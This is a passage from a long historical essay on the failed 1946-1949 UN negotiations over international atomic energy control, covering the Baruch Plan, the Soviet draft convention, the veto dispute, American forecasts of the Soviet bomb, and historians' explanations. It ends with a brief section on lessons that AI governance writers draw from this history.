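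He also cited the existing bans on poison gas and bacteriological warfare as precedents, and thought the case for banning atomic bombs, which killed mainly civilians in large cities, was stronger. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had answered this argument in committee on 26 July 1946. According to a press report, Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he listed earlier bans that had failed, on poisoned wells, explosive projectiles and dum-dum bullets. He said that thirty countries had signed the gas protocol of 1925, yet all the major states had continued researching gas and bacteria.

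The gas protocol was also a weak precedent because it banned only the use of gas. Countries could keep stocks, so a government that thought of using gas had to expect gas in return. The Soviet draft would have abolished stocks of atomic bombs as well as banning their use. A government that hid a few bombs while every other country destroyed its own would have faced no atomic retaliation, and would have gained far more by cheating than it could have from a secret store of gas.

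Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, made the argument with an analogy at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). He asked the Council to imagine that Chicago had decided to stop slaughtering cattle. The simplest course, he said, would be to ban slaughter and enforce the ban. The city's butchers, hoping to get round it, would propose to control the ore for the metal in their knives first, then the workshops that made the knives, and only then discuss a ban. Manuilsky said that the danger lay in the actions of men and that the United States wanted to control things instead.

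The slaughterhouse comparison fails because secret bomb-making is harder to find than a slaughterhouse. By the end of 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that detecting secret bomb manufacture was "almost impossible", and that it was therefore vital to stop anyone from accumulating unauthorised nuclear fuel. Mines, reactors and separation plants had features that inspectors could look for. The Soviet draft prohibited assembling the weapon, the final step and the hardest to detect, and left the more visible steps to a later agreement.

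### Three months without inspectors

If the convention had come into force on 1 January 1947, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs by 1 April, and both countries would have had to pass their criminal laws by 1 July. The second committee would still have been discussing how to police production. The Soviet Union did not present a detailed inspection scheme until 11 June 1947, and even if everyone had accepted it that day, recruiting inspectors and sending them out would have taken more time. The ban would have rested on each government's word for months at least, and for years if the talks had gone as they actually did.

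Americans worried about what the Soviet Union might build during that time, but the Soviet Union could not have checked on the United States either. The number of American bombs was secret, so if the American government had announced that it had destroyed them all, Soviet officials could not have known whether it had kept two or three. They would also have had to trust that the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were no longer producing material for weapons. The draft's lack of verification is odd, given that the Soviet government accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

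When delegates said that a ban could be broken, Gromyko replied that so could every international agreement, and that normal relations between countries would be impossible without such agreements. But the harm from a violation depends on the treaty. A country that finds its partner cheating on a trade agreement can raise its own tariffs the next week, but if it had destroyed its bombs and then learned that its rival had some, it might need months or years to replace them.

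### Committee meetings in July

The delegates spent much of July 1946 deciding what to discuss first. On 12 July Evatt listed the disagreements they would have to resolve. The first was whether to negotiate a convention that only outlawed atomic weapons, or to include the ban in a general plan with effective controls. Committee 2, which handled the main proposals, met on 17 July, and the Mexican delegate asked it to begin with the Authority. Gromyko did not object, but he wanted the convention to follow immediately, because he thought it artificial to separate the two questions. The committee agreed to take up the convention after the Authority and a list of topics the UN secretariat was preparing.

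Gromyko rejected the American plan at the next meeting, on 24 July. He defended the veto and national sovereignty, and objected that the Authority would decide for itself whether a case was minor or had to go to the Security Council, which would make it almost independent of the Council. He thought the American reading of Article 51, the Charter's article on self-defence, changed its meaning entirely, and did so through a separate agreement instead of an amendment. He said the Soviet Union could not accept the proposals in their present form, "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

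The other delegates did not answer him that day. The Australian delegate wanted to study the speech in full before anyone discussed it. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada proposed looking for areas of agreement, and Alexandre Parodi of France warned that the committee could move too fast and end in deadlock. On 26 July the committee considered the Soviet draft. Gromyko said that only a government's unwillingness to discuss the subject in a practical way could prevent a convention, and repeated that nations would punish violators within their own borders.

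Five days later, at the meeting on 31 July, he said it was a misinterpretation that the Soviet Union favoured only national action against violators, according to the N.Z. Press Association's report *Atomic Energy Control*. He said the Soviet plan presupposed that the Security Council would act and, if necessary, impose sanctions. He added that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace.

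The correction addressed one gap in the draft convention by making a government that broke the ban answer to the Security Council rather than only to itself. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. Gromyko also weakened his own case by playing down inspection, because the Council could not punish a violation that no one had found.

That same day the committee put the political dispute aside and asked the scientists whether effective control was possible. On 8 October it unanimously accepted a Canadian proposal to examine the safeguards needed at each stage of production. This kept the Soviet delegation in the talks through the autumn, although the Soviet scientist had approved the technical report with the reservation that most of its conclusions were "hypothetical and conditional".

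### Letters and cables to Moscow

Skobeltsyn wrote his warning to Molotov and Beria four days after that unanimous vote. He complained that the Soviet Union was conducting a "passive defense" in the UNAEC and urged it to be more active. The other delegations were about to begin detailed talks on verification, which the Soviet Union seemed to oppose altogether.

Molotov was then preparing to address the General Assembly, which was discussing reductions in all kinds of armaments. In a cable to Stalin on 27 October, he outlined a four-point proposal that treated a ban on the military use of atomic energy as the most urgent part of disarmament. None of the four points dealt with international control. The next day Stalin told the American journalist Hugh Baillie of the United Press that strict international control was necessary. According to the Wilson Center, it was presumably no coincidence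 that Stalin's statement came so soon after Skobeltsyn's letter.

On 29 October Molotov presented his four points and attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. He warned that atomic bombs on one side might be met with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" on the other. The American delegation replied that his proposal did not address control. Molotov reported this criticism to Stalin on 7 November and, in response, suggested a fifth point, a plan for permanent inspection within the Security Council system. Stalin approved it two days later.

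This was the largest Soviet change of position in 1946. In July Gromyko had called inspection overrated, but by November Stalin had accepted that it would be permanent. The cables do not establish whether he expected any inspectors to arrive, but they show that the concession was a response to criticism in the Assembly and that its wording protected the veto, which the Soviet Union cared about most. Inspectors "within the Security Council system" would report to a body in which Moscow could block any action.

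Late in November Molotov proposed a slight change to the fifth point, and Stalin approved that too. The American delegation then submitted its own draft resolution. On 2 December Molotov advised Stalin to accept it as a basis, with amendments that would make the call for a ban more urgent. Stalin agreed the next day. He told Molotov to insist on certain wording but not to introduce additional points, which he expected to fail.

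### The resolution of 14 December 1946

The General Assembly adopted the resulting text unanimously on 14 December. Each side had obtained wording it could quote against the other, as at the Moscow conference a year earlier.

Two passages in the Assembly's resolution were useful to the Soviet Union. In the third paragraph, the Assembly described the prohibition of atomic weapons as an "urgent objective", and in the sixth it placed the future system of control and inspection "within the framework of the Security Council".

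The United States could quote the fourth paragraph, which asked the Security Council to speed up its work on one or more conventions that would both prohibit atomic weapons and set up international inspection and control. The ban and the controls would go together, as Baruch wanted. A later part of the sixth paragraph also helped the Americans. The inspection bodies would take their powers from the conventions that set them up, so governments could give them powers that did not depend on a vote in the Council.

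Gromyko argued in February 1947 that the resolution made a separate ban an urgent task, but the fourth paragraph, which he quoted in support, gave the ban no priority over the controls. It did allow for more than one convention, and a government could have read that as permission to sign the ban first. His complaint about the Security Council was stronger, because the UNAEC majority later wrote of an agency "within the United Nations", which was looser than the phrase the Assembly had adopted.

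### Ten votes to none

On 5 December, without waiting for the Assembly, Baruch gave the UNAEC findings and recommendations for its first report. The report was due by the end of the month, when several members would leave. Gromyko cabled the text to Moscow on 16 December (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*).

One of Baruch's proposed findings directly answered the Soviet draft. He argued that a treaty outlawing the bomb was an essential part of control, but that it could not by itself ensure that states used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes or protect those that kept the rules. The ban therefore had to be part of a single treaty that also provided for inspection and control, covering both peaceful and military production because the two were the same until a very late stage.

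The UNAEC decided by majority, and the Soviet Union had no veto there. On 17 December Gromyko asked for more time to study the proposals. Three days later the commission accepted the principles behind them and told its Working Committee to match the wording to the Assembly's resolution where the two covered the same subject. The Soviet delegate took no part when the committee discussed the draft report on 27 December. The Polish delegate took part but said there was no benefit in continuing with a report until the permanent members of the Security Council had agreed on principles.

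The commission voted on the afternoon of 30 December. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the session for the New York *Herald Tribune*. Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian. He wanted the veto clause removed and asked the commission to go through Baruch's proposals item by item. He called it "light-minded" to say, as Baruch had, that only a would-be violator needed a veto. Baruch then moved the adoption of the whole report. In the debate that followed, the Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, to show how much the twelve governments agreed on, but did not press it. The report passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The text sent to the Security Council was dated 31 December.

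Even with a separate vote, everything else would probably not have received twelve votes, because Gromyko also objected to other points, including the looser wording about the Security Council. But a separate vote would have forced him to say which parts of the control system he accepted.

He made one concession in his speech, calling it indisputable that control and inspection bodies should work under their own rules, with majority decisions "in appropriate cases". The Soviet Union used the same phrase in the amendment it offered early in 1947. Wu's charge that Baruch ignored this amendment is fairer than its date suggests. Baruch had left office by then, but he was present when Gromyko first offered the idea to the UNAEC, and he responded by asking for a vote. Molotov had also endorsed majority voting for the inspectors' daily work during the autumn Assembly, so the American delegation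 had had several weeks to ask what "appropriate cases" meant.

### The reports of 1947 and 1948

The Security Council discussed the first report early in 1947 without settling anything. Gromyko called the American proposals one-sided and said they would give one country a monopoly on atomic energy, although he thought no monopoly could last. In March the Council returned the matter to the UNAEC.

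By their own account, the delegates had considered many important questions only in broad outline, including how to staff and finance the Authority, what research it could do, and how countries would move to full control. The majority spent the spring and summer on the Authority's powers. The Soviet Union offered amendments to the first report, and in June it proposed periodic inspection of plants that would stay in national hands.

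The second report, in September 1947, developed the majority's design for the Authority further but did not resolve the basic dispute. Ten members voted for it, the Soviet Union voted against, and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had moved from abstention to opposition after making its most detailed offer. In its view, the majority had kept working on international management while a Soviet plan for national management under inspection was pending.

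The ten votes came from a different group of countries than in 1946. Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands had left the Security Council, and so the UNAEC, at the end of that year, and Belgium, Colombia and Syria had replaced them. The majority could take this as evidence that its plan appealed to governments of many kinds. Soviet officials could expect to be in the minority on the board of any Authority as well, since three of the twelve seats had changed hands without gaining them a vote.

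In April 1948 the majority rejected the Soviet inspection scheme, which left it no Soviet proposal to examine. The Soviet Union had not accepted the majority's plan. The third report, which the UNAEC's chairman sent to the Security Council on 26 May, recorded the impasse. The majority recommended that the commission suspend its negotiations until the General Assembly found that the situation had changed, or until the sponsors of the Assembly's January 1946 resolution (the five permanent members of the Security Council and Canada) found a basis for agreement.

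Wu dates the first report to December 1947 and the third to 7 May 1948, but the UN's copy of the first report shows that its correct date is December 1946.

### The veto of June 1948

The three reports came before the Security Council in June 1948. Gromyko asked it to look for ways to overcome the disagreements instead of merely recording them, but he offered no new terms. He described the Baruch Plan as a kind of international trust under American control. Manuilsky said that suspending the UNAEC's work, as proposed, would leave the most barbarous weapon in history without any control.

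On 22 June, two years after Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment, the Council voted on an American resolution to approve the reports. Nine members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. The Soviet vote was a veto, so the resolution failed and the Council did not approve the plan.

McNaughton immediately proposed to send the reports to the General Assembly without asking the Council to approve anything. Delegates argued over whether his resolution was procedural and therefore exempt from the veto. Philip Jessup, the American delegate, said that it plainly was procedural, since the reports were already public and any member of the United Nations could put them on the Assembly's agenda. Gromyko insisted that it was a matter of substance. The great powers' declaration of 1945 allowed him to force a vote on that question and veto a finding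 that the resolution was procedural. He chose not to, and told the Council that he had kept his word. The resolution passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining.

He lost little by not using the veto, because it would only have delayed a debate that Jessup had shown to be unavoidable. The earlier veto had kept the UNAEC in existence with its old instructions. Faris El-Khouri of Syria, who was presiding, pointed out that by failing to approve the third report, the Council had also failed to approve the suspension of talks. Nobody seems to have intended this result, though it was what the Soviet Union and Ukraine said they wanted.

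### The offer of simultaneous treaties

The Soviet Union changed its position again at the General Assembly that autumn. Andrei Vyshinsky, who led its delegation, denied that his government had ever thought a ban was enough, and recalled that Stalin had called for strict control. He said that, to reach agreement, the Soviet Union would accept a ban and a control system that came into force at the same time.

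On paper, this proposal gave up the order of steps that Gromyko had defended since June 1946. The United States would no longer have to destroy its bombs before countries had agreed on controls, and the second agreement could not fail after the first had taken effect. It was the Soviet Union's most direct answer to the main objection to its draft convention.

Two disagreements remained. The first was about the kind of control. Vyshinsky still meant periodic inspection of nationally owned plants, which the majority had rejected in April and most governments thought inadequate. The second was about timing. The offer would have brought both treaties into force together, but the controls would have existed in law before they worked in practice. If the three-month deadline in the 1946 draft had still applied and both treaties had come into force on 1 January 1949, the United States would have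 had to finish destroying its bombs by 1 April. By then the inspectors would have had legal authority, but they could not yet have searched the Soviet Union. Groves had thought that a full transition would take at least five years.

A willing negotiator could have tried to narrow that second gap by asking, for example, whether the Soviet Union would tie the destruction of the bombs to the completion of a first round of inspections. The majority preferred the plan it already had. Vyshinsky also made such a question harder to ask by accusing the United States of bad faith. He said it had first insisted on inspection as the best method of control, then lost interest once the Soviet Union proposed it. In fact, the Board of Consultants had rejected inspection without international ownership in March 1946, fifteen months before Gromyko presented his scheme.

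On 4 November 1948 the Assembly approved the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The resolution, which had begun as a Canadian draft, adopted the findings of the first report and the proposals of the second as the basis for international control. The Assembly asked the UNAEC to continue its work, despite the advice to suspend the talks, and asked the six sponsors to consult one another.

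The vote showed wide support for the American position but could not bring the plan into effect. The Assembly could only recommend that the Soviet Union join, and a control system without it would have left out the country the other members most wanted to inspect.

### The end of the talks

The UNAEC met again in 1949 but found nothing new to negotiate. Its chairman wrote to the Security Council on 29 July, and the Council's agenda shows that members took up his letter on 16 September. A week later Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

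The test ended the American monopoly on which both proposals had rested. The Soviet draft of 1946 would have required only the United States to destroy weapons. The same clause would now apply to both countries, and each would need to know whether the other had complied. Yet the two governments hardly changed their arguments. In the records of the UN General Assembly, an American delegate still argued that the majority plan combined the promise to give up the bomb with enforcement, while a new Soviet proposal contained the promise without effective means of enforcing it. The UNAEC talks were suspended in November 1949.

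## Explanations of the Soviet refusal

The Soviet Union was already building an atomic bomb when Gromyko asked the UNAEC to ban such weapons. Many historians think this is enough to explain the refusal, because Stalin had chosen the bomb before anyone offered him terms. Others attribute the refusal to the American terms, or to a transition that would have made each country vulnerable to the other. Several historians hold more than one of these views.

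### Stalin's decision of August 1945

Soviet scientists had been working on uranium since 1942, but on a small scale. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government set up a Special Committee under Beria to build a bomb as fast as possible. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whose 2008 history draws on archives in both countries, write that the bomb became Stalin's "problem No. 1". In *The Nuclear Age*, a review of their book, Bischof (2010) also summarises their finding that Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate Soviet diplomat, persuaded Stalin to make some concessions on international control. But Stalin wanted only a "semblance of cooperation", in an organisation where his veto could halt the matter.

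Skobeltsyn's letter of October 1946, which gave advice on how to negotiate a ban on the bomb, went to Molotov and also to Beria, who was in charge of building the Soviet bomb.

About forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have gone on to build a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The Wilson Center quotes this recollection from a 2009 book by Gromyko's son. It leaves unclear whether better terms could have changed Stalin's mind. They might have, in principle, if he wanted a bomb because he did not expect the Americans to disarm, but not if he wanted one whatever they did. Gromyko also had only a distant view of Stalin's thinking, since Stalin largely decided atomic policy himself and gave his diplomats little freedom.

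Stalin's decision to build a bomb does not by itself prove that he would have refused every treaty. Britain also restarted its bomb project after Hiroshima, yet it voted for the majority plan in 1946 and 1947. A government may arm while it negotiates in case the talks fail. Stalin's attitude to the weapon is better evidence, because it suggests that he had little to gain from international control. According to the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, he did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up with the United States or make up the difference with conventional forces, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory.

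David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, gives a more cautious version of this explanation in his Wilson Center article. Stalin wanted a bomb, and he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Soviet delegates therefore needed a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan, even if they thought an agreement impossible or undesirable. The later Soviet concessions on inspection and timing are hard to interpret for this reason, because the government would have made them whether it wanted a treaty or only wanted to look reasonable.

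### Baruch's terms

Some critics argue that Baruch turned a plan the Soviet Union might have discussed into an ultimatum. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he came to believe that the Soviet Union would have to accept the plan's terms, because "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Summerscales writes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once.

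Oppenheimer, who had written much of that report, called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". In January 1948 he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but that Americans also had to ask why they had failed in something so important to them. He thought the United States should have approached the Soviet leaders directly, at the highest level, instead of relying on UN bodies with little diplomatic power.

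Baruch's changes made the plan harder to accept, especially on the veto, but Soviet delegates also had serious objections to much of what he had kept. The Board of Consultants had already proposed the foreign managers, the early survey of Soviet uranium and the late transfer of the American bombs. *Pravda*'s first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report had also allowed.

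Some scholars make the harsher charge that the American government did not expect its proposal to succeed and wanted Moscow to take the blame. Craig and Radchenko write that the plan was "never meant to be a serious proposal". Shane Maddock, a historian of American nuclear policy, argues that Baruch designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union was doing much the same.

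Truman had domestic reasons for this. After the discovery of the Soviet spy ring in Canada, any scheme that involved trusting Moscow would have been "political suicide" for him, according to another review of Craig and Radchenko, Times Higher Education's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. The two historians suspect that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover leaked the spy story to stop international control. They also compare the Baruch Plan with the offer of Marshall Plan aid to Eastern Europe, which they think also put Moscow in the wrong whatever it did. Bischof doubts the comparison because historians still disagree about how serious the Marshall Plan offer was.

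Baruch's private meetings do not fit the propaganda theory well. In August 1946 his team was still asking senior officers whether any bombs should remain in the world and who should hold them. People who were sure of a Soviet refusal had less need to answer such questions. Zaidi and Dafoe, citing Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*, suggest that Baruch changed the plan for other reasons. He wanted to appear as its author, to limit the American risk if it failed, and perhaps to protect private business. They also report that most historians think his team preferred no agreement to a weaker one, since the United States would then keep its lead for decades. On this reading, Baruch would have welcomed a Soviet acceptance but saw little reason to make concessions to get it.

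Experts also put little pressure on him to revise the plan. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe also cite, found that American scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on keeping domestic atomic energy under civilian control than on analysing the international proposals.

### Neither side safe in the transition

A third explanation puts less weight on anyone's motives. Craig and Radchenko argue, according to Open Road Media's summary of their book, that the bomb made partial cooperation useless because intermediate measures would have protected nobody, and that no two countries were less prepared for complete cooperation than the United States and the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that any order of steps or level of inspection would have felt safe to both sides.

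Bechhoefer, whom Wu quotes, wrote that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance "would leave the United States naked". He thought this might explain why the Americans never set out the plan's stages in detail.

Goldschmidt's *A forerunner of the NPT?* describes a memorandum that the physicist Niels Bohr wrote for the American Secretary of State in May 1948. Bohr blamed distrust for the deadlock and asked the countries that had pioneered atomic energy to begin "openness on a mutual basis". But mutual openness would have exposed Soviet plants to the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs.

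Rivals can make partial agreements about atomic weapons, and the structural explanation goes too far if it rules them out. The United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on strategic weapons in May 1972, when each had a large arsenal and a few hidden bombs would have made little difference. In 1946 there were about nine bombs in the world, all American, and both plans were supposed to bring the number to zero. A country that secretly kept three would then have had a monopoly, so even a small failure of inspection would have been dangerous.

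### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years, according to Wu, although a few people expected one sooner. The table gives forecasts from Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The Office of Reports and Estimates was the CIA's analytical branch.

| Date | Forecaster | Expected Soviet bomb |
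|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | General Groves, to the House of Representatives | In 5 to 20 years |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Perhaps in 6 years |
| November 1945 | General Groves, to the Senate | In 15 to 20 years, if the work was completely secret |
| December 1945 | Senator Vandenberg | Perhaps in 2 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | In 5 years |
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Between 1950 and 1953 |
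| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Most probably in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest |

On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the Office repeated its forecast that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. According to the National Security Archive, the Office's analysts repeated the forecast again three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced it had taken place.

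The analysts' main error was to underestimate the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Groves had secretly used an Anglo-American purchasing body, the Combined Development Trust, to gain control of about 97 per cent of the world's output. Analysts used pre-war geological surveys to estimate what the Soviet Union had left, and did not know that it was mining usable deposits in the Urals. Much of its ore was only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, while American sources were 50 per cent or richer. This slowed the Soviet project, but less than the analysts assumed.

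The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the surveys. Early in 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole American industry made 3 to 5 tons a year. Such pure calcium was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were large enough to produce up to 60 tons of metal a month. But the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had only about 2,700 tons of uranium oxide, including reserves, so they concluded that it probably had nothing larger than a small pilot reactor.

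Groves also had a poor opinion of Soviet industry. In 1946 alone, Soviet economic output was about fourteen times the total cost of the American bomb project, according to a rough calculation that the researcher Carl Shulman gave to Zaidi and Dafoe. Groves correctly expected uranium and heavy industry to be the hardest problems, Gordin explains, but he did not allow for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Groves also seems to have ignored what Soviet spies had learned about the American project. The physicists' lower estimates were closer to the truth partly by luck, because they gave more weight to the physics and less to these industrial difficulties.

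Many people predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in "five years", and Gordin found that people who said this in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Forecasters seldom specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and their apparent agreement made the number seem more reliable than it was.

### A long monopoly and a bomb within reach

The belief that its atomic monopoly would last gave the United States less reason to compromise. If the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, the Americans could let the talks fail in 1946 and still be the only atomic power in the early 1960s, but if it needed four, they would soon lose the monopoly anyway. In the earlier threshold formula, a long monopoly raised the value of stopping and so the amount of trust the United States needed to continue. Wu notes that American officials sought international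 control because they expected the monopoly to end, but thought they could insist on their own terms because they did not expect it to end soon.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman's belief early in 1946 that the American atomic monopoly would last a long time came directly from Groves. Groves kept the uranium purchases secret, so few officials could examine his reasoning or ask what would happen if the Soviet Union found more ore.

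Some Americans who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner were just as firm. Vandenberg estimated two years in December 1945, while he was pressing the administration for stricter safeguards. Bush expected one within about four years, and his plan still had the United States surrender its bombs last. Expecting a Soviet bomb soon could make a careful official more afraid of a weak treaty, because the United States might disarm just as the Soviet Union completed its secret preparations. Shorter forecasts would therefore have made agreement more urgent for Washington without necessarily softening its terms.

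A treaty in 1946 would have required the Soviet government to give up the bomb a few years before it had one. If it waited, it could negotiate as an atomic power. Molotov hinted in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb "has long ceased to be a secret". This was partly a bluff, since progress was uneven and a claim to have the bomb might deter an American attack. According to an American intelligence report of 1948, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. But Stalin did not need to know the date of the first test to think that waiting would help him. Both governments expected to lose little by waiting, though the Americans were mistaken.

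### Conceding one point at a time

One way to weigh the four main disputes is to imagine the United States conceding one point and keeping the rest of its plan. The Soviet archives help only in part. Most of the cables that Holloway discusses date from the last three months of 1946, well after Gromyko had rejected the American proposals. *The Evolution of Stalin's Postwar Perception of External Threat* was written when a considerable part of Stalin's personal archive was still closed. For the rest, historians have to rely on what Soviet delegates accepted and refused in public.

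The Soviet Union would very probably still have refused if Baruch had not tried to remove the veto over punishment. Gromyko would still have feared for the Soviet economy, because an Authority that decided by majority would have owned reactors on Soviet soil, and a Security Council veto could not have blocked its decisions. The United States would have lost little by conceding the point. Zaidi and Dafoe agree with Acheson and Lippmann that the veto would not have mattered once a great power had broken the treaty. The concession would also have deprived Soviet delegates of a convenient argument. Bechhoefer complained that Baruch had let them oppose the plan "for the wrong reason" and talk about great-power unity instead of the details of control.

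Without Baruch's penalties, the plan would have looked more like the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The Soviet government had about eleven weeks to respond to that report before Baruch spoke, and it showed cautious interest but made no offer. It objected to sanctions it could not block, but it did not oppose penalties in principle. Its own draft convention made violations a crime, and Gromyko later accepted sanctions by the Security Council. Removing the penalties would therefore have addressed the same Soviet objection as restoring the veto, and left the same problems of ownership and timing. Holloway's cables begin in October 1946, so they do not show how seriously Stalin considered the March report by itself.

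On the order of disarmament, an American concession could have produced a Soviet signature. If the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls later, the Soviet Union could hardly have rejected its own draft convention. But the ban would have had no inspectors, and Beria's committee could have continued its work in secret. If the United States had agreed to destroy its bombs first but kept international ownership in the plan, the Soviet Union would have been much less likely to accept. Soviet policy was more flexible about timing than about ownership. In 1948 Vyshinsky gave up the demand for a ban before controls but still insisted that nations keep their own plants.

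No available document shows whether Stalin would have stopped his own project if the Americans had disarmed. Gromyko's recollection suggests that Stalin never expected to face that choice. *The Time of Inconstancies*, a Russian study of early atomic diplomacy, treats the Bikini tests as an important part of the contest, which it calls "a mutual exercise in bad judgment". The tests may well have confirmed Stalin's expectations, but the basic Soviet position came first, since Gromyko presented his draft twelve days before the first explosion.

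If the United States had given up international ownership and accepted Gromyko's June 1947 proposal for periodic inspection of national plants, the Soviet Union would have found it awkward to refuse its own proposal. But under the stages in the American plan, inspectors would have arrived while the United States still had its bombs and the Soviet Union was building secret plants deep inside its territory. Soviet officials would have had to declare those plants or hide them and risk discovery. Stalin's cables of November 1946 approved permanent inspection in principle, but they do not show whether he would have admitted an inspector to a plant making plutonium for his own bomb.

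Joseph Lieberman, a historian of the talks and later a US senator, suggested that if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, the Soviet government might have felt safer from invasion and relaxed its opposition to foreign inspectors. Wu thought it impossible to prove or disprove this idea. Recognition would at least have addressed the Soviet fear of invasion, which better atomic clauses could not remove, but it would have given Stalin no new reason to abandon the bomb.

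Testing the disputes separately can make each look less important than it was, because if several were each enough to prevent agreement, settling only one would still have left the two sides without a deal. The United States could have settled them all by accepting national ownership, periodic inspection, the veto and early disarmament together. But that would have meant accepting the Soviet plan and trusting Stalin to carry out the rest of it.

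### Several sufficient causes

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and that removing one would probably not have prevented it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. They also think that an agreement, if governments had reached one, might soon have broken down. In their view, only very different circumstances could have made international control possible:

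- The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.
- The two countries' interests in Europe and Asia might have conflicted less, because the Soviet Union was less expansionist or the United States more tolerant of its expansion.
- They might have had equal conventional and atomic forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
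- Their leaders might have looked much further ahead, or been far more afraid of an arms race.
- The United States might have attacked the Soviet atomic programme or forced the Soviet Union to stop it.

The United States had about 170 atomic bombs when the Soviet Union exploded its first in 1949, so the events of that year did not test the possibility of equal forces. An attack would not have produced the kind of agreement that either government was discussing, though some Americans wanted to use force for that purpose. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that threatened to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

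Zubok's suggestion complicates the claim that the failure had many sufficient causes. Stalin decided Soviet policy on the bomb, inspection and Eastern Europe, so his death might have changed all three at once. These seemingly separate causes may therefore have depended partly on him. This does not make agreement likely without him, since the Americans would still have had to give up their bombs, but it makes the failure look less inevitable.

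Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is only one observation. A single large shock could have changed the outcome, so the failure of these talks is weak evidence about how often others would fail. They recommend studying how officials used information, formed beliefs and made plans, instead of drawing lessons mainly from the result. Historians can study the American forecasts this way, because officials made and revised them repeatedly and the forecasts can be compared with what the Soviet Union was doing. Soviet decisions are harder to study. Although Stalin decided to refuse, Zaidi and Dafoe found much less historical work on the Soviet Union than on the United States, and they concentrate on Washington.

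## Enforcement and great-power vetoes in proposed AI agreements

Writers on AI policy often turn to the atomic negotiations for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence and arms control. Others treat the history as a warning, or as evidence that governments can take radical proposals seriously for a time. Hatz argues that the two technologies need not be closely alike for any of these uses, because it is also useful to know why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February roundtable on applying the lessons of the nuclear age to AI.

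This literature discusses the Baruch Plan mainly for the lessons of its failure. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, in the RAND study *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), think the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They also think an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rival. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In their view, that treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the bomb out of other hands. They consider a similar basis for an AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

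The RAND study relies on one of several explanations of the Soviet refusal. Another is that Stalin would have built the bomb on any terms, in which case a fairer plan would also have failed. Fair terms may therefore be necessary for an AI agreement but not sufficient.

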